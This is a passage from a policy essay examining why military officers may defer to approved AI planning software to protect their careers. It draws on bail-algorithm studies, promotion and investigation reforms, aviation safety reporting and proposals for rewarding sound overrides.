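A judge who already knew that a defendant was at moderate risk would learn nothing more about the defendant from the recommendation. So if recommendations work only by conveying predictions, the judge's decisions should have stayed the same. Albright proposes instead that a recommendation makes some mistakes less damaging to the judge. When a released defendant commits a crime, the public can see the judge's error, but a judge who followed the recommendation set by law can shift part of the blame to the legislature.

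In a hypothetical example, a judge rates the downside of setting money bail at 1, allowing for the chance that the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail. The judge rates the downside of releasing someone who then offends at 10, and so will release defendants whose chance of offending is below 10 per cent. If the recommendation halves the downside of that mistake to 5, the judge will release anyone below 20 per cent, even though their view of how dangerous each defendant is hasn't changed.

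Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law, excluding offences for which the law also required police to stop making arrests. Releases without money bail rose by 50 per cent among low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. The rise was about 40 per cent among defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk.

Part of that rise came from the law's other requirement, that judges consider the risk level. This had been optional, so some judges may have been considering it for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already been using the level, Albright compared how they treated defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, before and after the law. At that line the level changes but the recommendation does not. The comparison implied that judges had already been using the level in about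 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 per cent, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent near the upper line.

A second check avoided the problem by using defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. Any judge could see without a score that they were low-risk. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for these defendants.

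This is good evidence that an official recommendation can change decisions without improving anyone's predictions. The evidence that it did so by reducing blame is weaker and mostly anecdotal. New York judges have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. After a defendant released on low bail killed someone, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. A school therapist, asked about an algorithm that flags patients at high risk, wondered how anyone could "just let them go".

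Other explanations also fit the Kentucky figures. Judges may have read the law as showing how much risk the public would accept, or felt a duty to respect the legislature's wishes. They also had to give a reason each time they overrode the recommendation, and a judge with a long list of cases might have preferred to avoid even a few words on the telephone.

Research on other recommendations has similar findings and similar gaps. Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who found that official sentencing guidelines still influenced sentences when someone had miscalculated them as too high or too low. Hausman (2024) found that releases by the US immigration enforcement agency halved after it removed release recommendations from its software, but the agency changed the software's predictions at the same time.

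The Kentucky law's effect was also limited. Before the law, which recommended lenient bail for 90 per cent of defendants, about 32 per cent received it. A rise of half would bring that to about 50 per cent, so judges were still rejecting the recommendation very often. The American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had barely reduced incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Lenient bail could rise without much reducing incarceration, because some defendants would have paid their bail and gone home anyway. Together, the findings suggest that a recommendation can change the average decision while having no effect on many individual judges.

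### Judges and officers

A bail judge is in a similar position to the captain at the river. Nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released, just as nobody can find out whether the trucks would have sunk at the crossing the captain avoided. Both are also likely to face criticism from people who know the case only from a summary.

But the captain depends on two superiors who write her evaluation report, while a judge who makes an unpopular decision has to worry about voters and the press. A judge also decides hundreds of similar cases, so one bad outcome is easier to weigh against the rest. The captain may make only one such decision a year, in front of a commander who has told everyone to use the software. These differences suggest that a recommendation could influence officers more than judges, though the norm of command accountability works against this,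 at least for commanders.

The Kentucky recommendation favoured release, the option more likely to end in a visible mistake, and judges chose release more often. Approved software could likewise make officers bolder. A commander who would normally decide against a doubtful strike might order it if Maven ranked the target highly, because the recommendation would offer some protection from blame if the strike went wrong.

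The judges may have been right to defer. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most chose their overrides no better than chance. According to Albright, they also found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, so fear of blame may explain some of the bad overrides. However, a tenth of the judges did at least as well as the algorithm, and a rule that penalised all judges for overriding would discourage them too.

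### The missing experiment

None of these researchers tested serving officers whose evaluations could depend on whether they followed or overruled a tool, and none varied the penalty for wrongly following a tool separately from the penalty for wrongly overruling it. The claim that officers defer to approved software to protect their careers is therefore still an inference from studies of students, cadets and judges.

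A suitable experiment could give captains and majors a planning problem with software advice and some evidence of their own, such as the scouting report. Before deciding, each would state privately which answer was probably right, with a small payment for accuracy and a promise that no evaluator would see it. Comparing the private answers with the decisions would separate defensive decisions from automation bias. A senior officer would afterwards write a mock evaluation report under rules that the participants knew in advance. Four groups would face different rules, and the threshold for deviating worked out earlier for the captain predicts how they should differ:

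| | Light penalty for a wrong override | Heavy penalty for a wrong override |
|---|---|---|
| **Light penalty for a wrong acceptance** | Baseline | Officers follow the software more |
| **Heavy penalty for a wrong acceptance** | Officers follow it less | Close to baseline |

If officers in both groups in the right-hand column followed the software equally often, general fear of mistakes would be the likelier cause. If they followed it much more when only a wrong override was heavily penalised, the difference between the penalties would be responsible.

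The sample would need to be larger than West Point's. Suppose officers override their own judgment 20 per cent of the time under one rule and 30 per cent under another. With one decision per officer, researchers would need about 290 officers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Collecting several decisions from each officer would reduce the number needed, but not in proportion, because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

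A companion study could test whether the penalties exist outside the laboratory. Researchers would give former selection board members files that differed only in whether the officer's error came from following approved software or from overruling it. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports a related study of the American public, which varied how much a drone did by itself and asked how much people blamed its operator for civilian deaths. However, the officers who write evaluation reports and sit on selection boards may think quite differently from the public about an operator's duties.

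Both designs are weak because a mock report cannot end a career, and officers who know researchers are watching may show more independence than they would at a headquarters. The services could run more realistic tests during existing exercises, where superiors already watch and assess their subordinates, but they would have to agree to tell some officers that a wrong override would count against them more than a wrong acceptance.

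## Have attempts to end zero-defect culture worked?

Senior leaders have condemned zero-defect culture for three decades, but most left in place the rules that encourage it. William Perry, defense secretary from 1994 to 1997, General Binford Peay, who led US Central Command for most of that period, and General Krulak of the Marine Corps all spoke out against it. Officers still had to compete for a limited number of promotions and leave if they weren't promoted. A 1980 law imposes that system, so no secretary or general could have ended it by speaking out. Congress changed the rules on adverse information in 2006 and 2019, both times requiring selection boards to see more of it.

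### Testing commanders at Fort Knox

The Army changed how it chose commanders before it changed how it treated mistakes. In November 2019 it announced that lieutenant colonels picked by a board as candidates for battalion command would also have to complete a five-day assessment at Fort Knox (U.S. Army, *Army announces new battalion commander selection program*, 2019). Besides the paper file, the Army would now consider physical, written and cognitive tests, interviews, and the opinions of peers and subordinates. General James McConville, then chief of staff, explained that battalion commanders influence soldiers' career decisions more than any other leader does (U.S. Army, *Officers vie for battalion command positions under new assessment process*).

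A version for colonels followed in 2020. *New Army Assessment Course Will Force Colonels to Think Like Generals* (2020) reports that assessors would judge candidates' potential for command solely on their performance in the five-day course. General Joseph Martin, the vice chief of staff, watched a rehearsal and said he wasn't sure he would have passed earlier in his career.

This helped officers with an old blemish on their records, but only once they reached Fort Knox. The board still used paper files to decide which lieutenant colonels could go, so an officer it rejected over one bad report never got the chance to do well in the tests there. Forgiving mistakes was not the main purpose of the new assessment, which an article in War on the Rocks presented as part of modernising the Army for future wars.

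The best evidence that the assessment measured something new is that it failed a lieutenant colonel whom a four-star general supported, so the assessors were not simply confirming who had powerful supporters. The general, Charles Hamilton, who led Army Materiel Command, improperly tried to help the officer get round the assessors, and lost his job in December 2024 after an inspector general's investigation. In 2025 the Army cancelled the programme and returned to choosing commanders by board, as Fox News reported.

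It is unclear whether commanders who passed the assessment were more tolerant of mistakes than those boards had chosen from files. The Army's annual survey already included a question on whether units held honest mistakes against people, so comparing answers from units under each group of commanders would have been a reasonable test.

### The orders of September 2025

Hegseth's speech of 30 September 2025 came with ten directives. In one of them, he gave the department 45 days, until 14 November, to revise its policy on adverse information. The Department of War memorandum complains of unproven allegations and "cumulative penalties for a single event". Hegseth wanted the revised policy to:

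- require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that an allegation is more likely true than not, before it counts as adverse information
- reinforce a ten-year limit on old material, with narrow exceptions
- stop successive promotion boards from considering the same information, unless the law requires it
- accept the services' own review procedures where the law does not require a special selection review board.

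The ten-year limit and the ban on repetition would help at different points in a career. Suppose an officer makes a mistake in the seventh year of service and comes up for major, lieutenant colonel and colonel in the 10th, 16th and 22nd years. The mistake is then three, nine and fifteen years old, so the ten-year limit excludes it only from the colonel board. Assume the guideline promotion rates of 80, 70 and 50 per cent and a hypothetical penalty of ten percentage points at each board that counts the mistake. With the ten-year limit alone, the officer has a 21 per cent chance of making colonel (0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50). If the ban on repetition let only the first board count the mistake, the chance would be 24.5 per cent (0.70 × 0.70 × 0.50).

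The exception for legal requirements could cancel much of that gain. The law requires that boards considering regular officers for major or above receive credible adverse information, and a finding remains credible after an earlier board has seen it. The department writes the regulations that apply this law, so it has some room to define "credible". It could also tell board members to ignore a finding that an earlier board had weighed, but they would still have read it, and they do not have to explain their votes.

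One change took effect immediately. Hegseth withdrew a 2021 department policy that had extended special selection review boards, or a similar review, to selection processes the statute didn't cover, and he let the services use other procedures. It is unclear whether the department ever issued the revision due in November.

Even a full revision would mostly help officers with unproven allegations or old findings, so it would probably not help the captain whose truck overturned at the river. If nobody inspected the far bank, an investigator can easily show that this was more likely than not her failure, and the finding will be recent when she is considered for promotion to major.

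In the U.S. Army account of his speech, Hegseth also links zero-defect culture with a different fear, which he calls "walking on eggshells". He means that leaders are afraid to enforce standards because subordinates might complain. Several of the directives make it harder to pursue complaints about discrimination or harassment, or to use the inspector general against a commander. These changes help a colonel accused of bullying more than a captain whose colonel blames her for a bad decision.

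Another directive adds more shortcomings to evaluation reports. Hegseth told the services to record fitness scores in them, not just passes and failures, and let the services deny promotion to people who miss the standard. This is fairer than punishing an unlucky decision, because officers can prepare for a published fitness test. But the missileers at Malmstrom also had a published pass mark, and they cheated to get perfect scores.

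### Investigations and frozen careers

The Army had started to change its investigations before the speech. In June 2025 it updated the regulation on administrative inquiries, the kind the captain would face, so that someone must assess whether an allegation is credible before other fact-finding begins. The Army normally puts a "flag" on the record of a soldier under investigation, which blocks promotion, new assignments and places at military schools. Task & Purpose's *Soldiers under misconduct investigation won't see careers stall under new Army policy* reports that a September change lets commanders waive many of those restrictions while the inquiry continues, except in cases involving serious offences such as sexual misconduct, domestic violence and murder.

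A delay can ruin a soldier's career even if the investigation clears them. Robert Capovilla, a lawyer who represents soldiers, said that clients had been kept out of promotion boards or Ranger School for months or even a year. Some were no longer competitive by the time they had proved their innocence. Rachel VanLandingham, a former Air Force lawyer, welcomed the extra discretion for commanders but wanted them to give a reason for each waiver and keep a record that others could review.

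Commanders who can convene courts-martial, including brigade commanders, can waive a flag, and generals can delegate that power to colonels. A brigade commander who has pressed everyone to use the planning software might refuse the captain a waiver but grant one to another captain who had an accident while following it. Without written reasons, nobody could tell whether the software was why the two were treated differently.

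Hegseth's September orders apply similar ideas to all the services. As far as the law permits, officials must assess a complaint's credibility within seven duty days, and commanders must close the investigations they order within 30 days. Except in limited circumstances, an open investigation should not by itself affect promotion. These deadlines will spare some innocent officers a long wait, but 30 days is not long to reconstruct what a planning program displayed, what data it had and what the officer knew. The captain needs those details to show that her decision was reasonable, while an officer who followed the software can point to its recommendation.

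### A wargame for future generals

In a memorandum of 20 May 2026, Hegseth ordered the services to factor "joint warfighting ability" (skill at fighting alongside other services) into promotion decisions for officers and senior enlisted leaders (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Eight days later Anthony Tata, the under secretary for personnel, set up a team to design a test for colonels and Navy captains being considered for their first star. Hegseth announced the test, called the Joint Warfighter Evaluation, on 22 September.

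Human Events' *Pentagon to require testing for generals before promotion* (2026) describes six versions of the test, one for each service and one for the Joint Staff, ranging from online simulations to in-person wargames. Candidates have to analyse a fight, explain a plan, adapt to an enemy and make decisions. From the fiscal 2027 promotion cycle, the results will count alongside the existing criteria. *Pentagon Adds Battlefield Test to General Officer Promotions* (Davis, 2026), a short summary of a report in The Hill, also lists written exams and "AI-enabled evaluations" as formats.

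Stuart Scheller, a Pentagon adviser who chaired the committee behind the test, argues that officers learn to impress their bosses, which is a different skill from doing the job well. A wargame lets assessors watch a candidate make a good decision that prevents an accident, whereas evaluation reports seldom mention such decisions. Katherine Kuzminski of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Task & Purpose that the test could also improve on the existing requirement for at least 22 months in a joint assignment, which officers can treat as a formality.

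Hegseth calls the test an "objective equalizer", and it may well be objective in that every candidate in a service faces the same problem. Whether it rewards independent judgment depends on the scoring. If graders compare each plan with a model answer, the safest approach is to guess what the designers had in mind, and a candidate with a better idea could lose marks.

The role of AI is an important unknown. If AI plays the enemy, the assessment could reward candidates who adapt to surprises. If it grades written plans, it might favour those that resemble the plans it was trained on. It could also advise the candidates, in which case the designers could include bad advice and see who notices. They could instead give marks for using the tool, but then a colonel who sensibly ignored its advice would lose points.

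Luck also affects scores based on results. Suppose a good plan wins a wargame 60 per cent of the time and a poor plan wins 40 per cent. If two officers each play once against the same simulated enemy, the one with the good plan will do better in 36 per cent of cases and worse in 16 per cent, and they will tie in the other 48 per cent. Assessors would need to run several games or judge the reasoning as well as the result.

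The test also comes late in a career. The Modern War Institute pointed out in its article on the battalion command assessment that only colonels who have passed every earlier step can become generals. At the promotion rates used above, about 72 of every 100 captains who stay and compete would never reach colonel and take the test, however good their judgment. The May memorandum also covers lower ranks, and its new measure could eventually affect captains, but the evaluation announced in September does not cover them.

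In July, 15 House Democrats questioned who was designing the test and on what authority. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Cisneros (2026), they objected that Scheller was helping to choose people for ranks he had not held. Scheller was court-martialled as a Marine lieutenant colonel after he publicly criticised the withdrawal from Afghanistan. The objection to his rank is weak, because designing a fair test takes different skills from commanding a division. The lawmakers also asked whether serving generals and admirals could reject the committee's criteria, which is a better question because whoever controls the scoring decides what counts as good judgment.

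### Dismissals and blocked promotions

Critics say Hegseth is replacing the fear of mistakes with a fear of displeasing him. By mid-2026 he had fired or sidelined 19 senior generals and admirals, according to ABC Audio (2026). They included General CQ Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the Navy's top officer. The administration gave no explanation in either case, Bowman (2026) reports for NPR.

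Hegseth also intervened in promotions after the boards had made their choices. In March 2026 it emerged that he had stopped four Army colonels, two of them Black and two of them women, from becoming brigadier generals. The Navy later selected 31 captains for promotion to one-star admiral, and he cut nine, including all three women, a defence official told the Associated Press. The other six were two Black men and four white men, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth blocks one-star promotions as Pentagon claims evidence of meritocracy* (2026), which cites The New York Times.

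The House Democrats' letter gives a total of 22 prospective one-star officers removed or blocked in a year, but the Army and Navy cases add up to 13. The lawmakers may have confused the officers removed or blocked with the captains who remained on the Navy list, who also numbered 22.

The department rejects the criticism. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called NPR's reporting "fake news" and said that promotions go to people who have earned them, under an "apolitical and unbiased" system. He told ABC that the department would never consider skin colour or gender. Defense secretaries have the authority to intervene for cause, though they have seldom used it this way. A secretary needs senior commanders he can trust. Critics such as Ricks have also long wanted civilian leaders to remove generals more readily.

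Ricks, however, was writing about generals who failed in combat, and Hegseth has not explained what these officers did wrong. An unnamed official told NPR that Hegseth was weeding out people deemed ideologically incompatible. If he had picked nine of the 31 Navy captains at random, all three women would have been among them only about 2 per cent of the time (9/31 × 8/30 × 7/29). Chance is unlikely to explain the result, but we can't tell from this figure whether he was biased or had a separate reason for each officer.

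The Jerusalem Post, citing The New York Times, reports that some of the Navy captains lost their promotions because they had taken part in diversity-related events. The military openly supported such events until 2025. If the report is correct, the military's approval at the time did not protect those officers later, and an officer who relies on approved software today might also have to answer to leaders with different views.

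Some evidence suggests that the removals have changed what officers expect. Several of the eight female Navy officers who spoke to the Associated Press thought their careers now had a ceiling. That does not show that anyone has become more cautious at work. But when Hegseth withholds his reasons, officers can't learn which behaviour to avoid, and some may avoid anything he might dislike. He has made it clear that he wants people to use AI, but none of the reported removals involved an officer who had rejected it, so any effect on decisions to override software is speculation.

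### An honest override under the new rules

It is too early to say whether the recent reforms have made officers less afraid of mistakes. The services may struggle to find out, since the GAO faulted them for not regularly reviewing their evaluation systems.

None of the reforms specifically covers an officer who overrules approved software in good faith and turns out to be wrong. Hegseth said in his speech that honest mistakes "should not define an entire career", and a sympathetic commander could apply that to the captain at the river. But he did not order investigators to judge her decision by what she knew at the time. Her rater does not have to mention the scouting report, and a board can still prefer a captain who never had an accident.

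Punishing all mistakes less severely would not necessarily change her decision either. If she cares only about her career, halving the penalties for wrongly overriding the software and for wrongly following it leaves the confidence she needs to override it unchanged. Leniency helps somewhat if she also cares about the mission. If the career penalties are 10 and 2, as before, and she gives sending the trucks to the wrong crossing a further weight of 2, halving the career penalties lowers the required confidence from 75 to 70 per cent.

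Leniency can even backfire if overriding the software involves extra paperwork. Suppose that she cares only about her career, and that the paperwork is a burden of 1. If the penalties fall by half and the paperwork stays the same, the confidence she needs to override the software rises from 92 to 100 per cent, because she has less to lose by following bad advice but just as much paperwork to do if she rejects it.

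## What would let an officer override a tool without risking a career?

By the rule worked out earlier, if the penalty is 10 for a wrong override and 2 for wrongly following the software, and a correct override earns nothing, the captain at the river has to be 83 per cent sure the software is wrong before overriding it. Punishing every kind of mistake more gently would barely change that threshold. A remedy has to change the ratio between the two penalties or reward correct overrides.

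### Changing the penalties

One way is to judge the captain's choice by what she knew when she made it, regardless of what happened to the trucks. C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College notes that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and that a successful one may have rested on spurious correlations. By this standard, a captain who acted on a fresh scouting report would have little to fear if a truck overturned, while one who ignored the report and followed the software would have to justify her choice even if the trucks got across.

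If reviewers excused 60 per cent of wrong overrides on these grounds, the expected penalty for a wrong override would fall from 10 to 4, and she would need to be 67 per cent sure rather than 83. But if they excused 60 per cent of wrong acceptances too, the expected penalty for those would fall to 0.8, and she would still need to be 83 per cent sure. The rule helps her only if reviewers also ask people who accepted a recommendation what evidence they had looked at.

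Investigators judged the captain of the Vincennes roughly this way, but not the captain of the Gettysburg. It is also "easy to second-guess something in an office later", as a faculty member at the War College says in Breaking Defense's *Let Leaders Off The Electronic Leash* (2017). If the captain wrote down her reasons before the trucks moved, reviewers would have something better than her memory. But if only overrides need a note, the extra work discourages them. Asking for the same two lines from officers who accept the tool's recommendation would remove that disadvantage.

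A second remedy is to review a sample of acceptances. The gap between 10 and 2 can arise even when both errors carry the same penalty on discovery. Suppose that penalty is 10, and superiors discover every wrong override but only one wrong acceptance in five, so the expected penalty for a wrong acceptance is 2. If reviewers checked a tenth of the acceptances that now escape attention, and recognised the bad ones, the expected penalty would rise to 2.8 and the threshold would fall to 78 per cent, low enough for a captain who is 80 per cent sure to override the tool. Checking half would raise the expected penalty to 6 and lower the threshold to 63 per cent.

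Airlines do something similar when they study recorded data from routine flights. The Army had no such programme for its helicopters before January 2025, when one of them collided with an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington and 67 people died. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) found that the Army's own systems held no reports of near misses around the airport. Other reporting systems had received an average of more than 18 reports a year of close calls there between airplanes and helicopters. On the helicopter route involved, 49 per cent of helicopters had exceeded the altitude limits at least once. Those flights had ended uneventfully, so the Army's safety staff did not know about them. No service has publicly described a comparable review of accepted AI recommendations.

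A drawback of sampling is that it adds to the penalties officers expect. Cutting the penalty for a wrong override from 10 to about 3.3 would produce the same 63 per cent threshold without making anyone more afraid.

Superiors could also give credit for sound deviations in evaluation reports. A reward of 1 for a correct override lowers the threshold to 77 per cent, but usually nobody can prove an override was correct. A rater could instead credit the captain's reasoning whether or not she turned out to be right. The same reward would then lower the threshold slightly further, to 75 per cent, because she would receive it every time. A reward above 4 would give her a career incentive to override the software even when she thought it was probably right, and ambitious captains might go looking for disagreements. Raters can already praise an officer's judgment in their comments, but none of the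 recent reforms calls for them to record good overrides.

The table shows how the remedies would combine. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Change | Penalty for a wrong override | Penalty for a wrong acceptance | Reward for a correct override | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 0 | 83% |
| Reviewers excuse 60% of wrong overrides | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Reviewers check half of the acceptances they now miss | 10 | 6 | 0 | 63% |
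| Raters credit correct overrides | 10 | 2 | 1 | 77% |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 1 | 36% |

Adopting all three at these strengths would go too far, because the captain would then override software she thought had a 60 per cent chance of being right, purely to protect her career. A service that wanted officers to choose the likelier answer would aim for a threshold near 50 per cent, and it would have to find out how officers saw the penalties before adjusting them.

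### Keeping safety inquiries apart from discipline

Civil aviation tackled a related problem in the 1970s, when it needed pilots to report their own errors. General Aviation News (2012) describes a United crew who had a close call on a night approach and told their company, which warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines. After a TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, set up a programme to collect such reports but received none.

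Pilots did not want to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. According to AOPA, the aircraft owners' association, the pilots' union proposed that NASA receive the reports instead, and the FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, insisted on strong promises of immunity. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds and NASA runs, opened in April 1976.

The immunity has limits. NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached. The FAA waives a penalty only if the violation was inadvertent, the person reports it within 10 days, and they have had no other violation in the past five years. A military version of these rules could protect an officer who pressed the wrong button, but it would not protect the captain if her override broke an order, because she overrode the software deliberately.

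Protection seems to increase reporting, though the evidence consists of simple before-and-after comparisons. In 2001 Denmark made reports confidential and barred prosecutors from using them against the person who reported. Reports of flight occurrences rose by more than 75 per cent over the next two years, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). But the same law made reporting compulsory, which may explain some of the increase.

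Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers after a Boeing 767 had to abandon its take-off at Amsterdam in 1998 because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. The court found some fault but imposed no punishment. Moxon writes that controllers' incident reports still fell by half. If officers react similarly, one well-known prosecution could undo years of reassurance.

Confidentiality is not always enough to keep reports coming in. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) describes an Air Force programme that is voluntary and protects people's identities, yet receives fewer reports than it used to. Aircrew may be flying less or tired of paperwork, but according to the article, nobody knows the reason.

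The armed forces have a stronger protection called safety privilege, which applies after an accident. Under the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), a safety investigation is meant only to prevent future accidents. A separate legal investigation gathers evidence for lawsuits and discipline, and the same people may not conduct both. Safety investigators can promise a witness confidentiality, and nobody may then use the witness's statements to support discipline or adverse administrative action, or as evidence before an evaluation board. The protection also covers the investigators' analysis and conclusions.

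The promise could apply to accidents involving AI. Investigators may offer it after aviation accidents, friendly fire, and accidents involving complex systems or specifically military operations. Maven could plausibly count as a complex system. An ordinary truck accident might not qualify, though the secretary of a military department can extend the promise to other cases.

Even where it applies, the captain would not be safe from the legal investigation. The promise must be explicit and documented, and investigators cannot give it to every witness automatically. It does not protect the same account if she repeats it to the legal investigator, or plain facts such as a log showing that she rejected the recommendation. Investigators who find that a crime contributed to the accident must suspend their work and notify the authorities. A judge may also order limited disclosure in a criminal trial.

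So safety privilege leaves an officer's threshold for overriding a tool roughly where it was, but it makes candour easier. An officer who followed software she distrusted because she feared for her career would be very unlikely to admit this to a disciplinary inquiry, but she might tell a safety investigator. The services could use safety interviews to learn whether defensive deference happens, and a safety centre could publish the findings with identifying details removed.

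Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps* reports that the Air Force wanted maintenance crews to sign nondisclosure agreements before they could see full accounts of accidents. A spokesperson said that keeping these accounts privileged lets people explain what happened without fear of discipline, but the moderator of an unofficial Facebook page for airmen suspected the service was tired of questions about accidents from Congress and the press. Both could be right, and outsiders cannot easily check whether a service has fixed a fault it keeps confidential.

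CSET proposes extending the habit of recording accidents to cover AI. Each unit would have a "responsible AI officer" who documents system flaws and users' mistakes and reports them to a higher authority. The captain could tell that officer about the soft ground the same afternoon, even if no truck had overturned. Whether she would might depend on whether the AI officer also answered to the colonel who wrote her evaluation.

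### Disciplined disobedience

In May 2017 General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, called for "disciplined disobedience" of orders, a bolder step than overriding software. *Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says* (Lopez, 2017) gives his example of an officer who is ordered to seize Hill 101 to destroy the enemy there, but arrives to find the enemy on Hill 102. Milley wanted the officer to take Hill 102 without calling back for permission, because the purpose matters more than the task.

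This is mission command applied to an order that is out of date. Milley expected enemies to jam communications, which would leave junior officers to decide alone, and he thought the Army's habit of over-specifying everything would lose wars. Barno and Bensahel (2017), in *Three Things the Army Chief of Staff Wants You to Know*, recall that one of his predecessors had already endorsed "selective disobedience" in the late 1970s.

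The recommended river crossing resembles Hill 101, but the captain has a stronger case for deviating than Milley's officer because a recommendation is not an order. She would be disobeying only if her commander had told everyone to accept the software's recommendations.

Milley, however, required that the disobedience serve the higher purpose and be morally and ethically correct, and he warned that people who disobeyed out of resentment would "get hammered". Vego's account of mission command for the U.S. Naval Institute is narrower. He would let subordinates depart from their mission only when the situation has changed drastically, quick action is necessary and the higher commander is in no position to decide, so a captain with time to radio for a decision would not qualify.

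The condition that matters most for careers is success. Milley said that a subordinate who achieves the intent deserves a medal, and "if they fail, you fire them". He would treat failures in less important matters as chances to teach. In the captain's terms, a medal worth 4 would lower her threshold for overriding from 83 to 63 per cent. If being fired doubled the penalty for a wrong override to 20, the threshold would rise to 77 per cent, leaving her only slightly more willing to deviate than she was at first.

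The War College faculty member who warned about second-guessing saw this gap at the time, asking how much failure the Army would underwrite and doubting that any rule could settle the question. The faculty member described an officer who loses contact, acts on initiative and causes a friendly-fire incident, and admitted that the Army was still working out whether it would stand behind that officer.

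Commanders have their own reason for caution. An article on obedience for the Modern War Institute warns that a subordinate who departs from a shared plan can confuse the commander, who remains responsible for the result, and that too many nonconformists produce anarchy. If engineers and fuel are waiting at the crossing the software chose, the captain may strand them by taking her better route. She can reduce that risk by telling everyone at once, and a commander could fairly require this in return for protecting her.

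### The case against protecting overrides

Michael Santoro's article for the Modern War Institute implies that most of these remedies protect the wrong thing. In his white van example, the operator may notice the van's timing, movements or proximity to known fighters. Santoro argues that engineers can in principle build such cues into the model if they are systematic enough to guide a person. Otherwise, the operator may be relying on an intuition shaped by stress and fatigue.

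He also objects that case-by-case overrides make the balance between missed threats and civilian harm depend on which operator is on shift, when accountable leaders should set it in line with doctrine and law. He would have operators monitor the system as a whole instead.

Officers may be overconfident, which is a serious objection to lowering the threshold from 83 to 63 per cent. The change adds overrides by officers who are between 63 and 83 per cent sure, and if their confidence is accurate, most of those overrides will be right. But suppose that officers who feel 70 per cent sure are right only 40 per cent of the time. In 100 such disagreements, following the software would produce 40 errors and overriding it would produce 60. The danger is real, since most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A service that protects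 overrides should track how often they are right, and withdraw the protection for kinds of decision where officers do badly.

Santoro's proposal doesn't remove the career problem, though. A monitor who declares that the system is failing deviates further than the captain does, because the declaration may halt an operation that senior people want to continue. If a false alarm harms the monitor 10 times as much as missing a real failure, the monitor will stay quiet unless more than 91 per cent sure that the system is failing.

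Monitors also depend on what people in the field tell them. If ten captains each see that the software has recommended a bad crossing but follow it without objecting, the monitor sees ten acceptances and may conclude that the system is working. Protecting honest overrides, or at least honest objections, helps give Santoro's monitors the evidence they need.

The collision near Washington shows that monitoring can fail even when the evidence exists. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), data had shown repeated close encounters, and the FAA had not acted on concerns raised by local controllers. Price reports that people in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues. Freedom to report is of limited use unless someone has both the authority and a reason to act on the reports.

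Santoro makes a stronger case about who should answer for errors. He would extend the military's existing distinction between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing to the engineers who design a system and the officials who buy it. Someone who ignored a known fault would bear more responsibility than someone who tested the system properly and missed a fault. In the McCain case, by contrast, the Navy prosecuted people who had used the console or trained others on it.

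Writing for the US Army War College, Pfaff proposes judging the officer and the software together rather than separately. A forecast of what the enemy will do may remain disputable even afterwards, so for tasks like that he would ask how well people, software and procedures fit the situation. He would check whether they detect what matters, explain it plausibly, and revise their view as results come in. He would have commanders and staffs repeat this assessment in every decision cycle, so that they notice when the fit is getting worse.

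He adds, drawing on the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. An officer who rarely sees the software fail may be badly prepared to catch a serious failure. Occasional overrides, even unnecessary ones, may help officers stay able to catch such failures.

In the river case, a reviewer following Pfaff's approach would ask why the software never received a scouting report that the captain had read. The reviewer would then treat the override as evidence of a gap in the system as well as one officer's decision, and the remedy might be a better data link. CSET similarly recommends assessing the person and the machine as a single system, and regularly recertifying units that use such systems.

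Neither Pfaff nor CSET explains how to turn a judgment about a team into an evaluation of one captain. Promotion boards choose individuals, so somebody still has to decide how much of the team's failure belongs in her file. If superiors split the blame between the officer and the software when she wrongly accepted its recommendation, but blamed her alone when she wrongly overrode it, judging the team would make following the tool even safer for her career.
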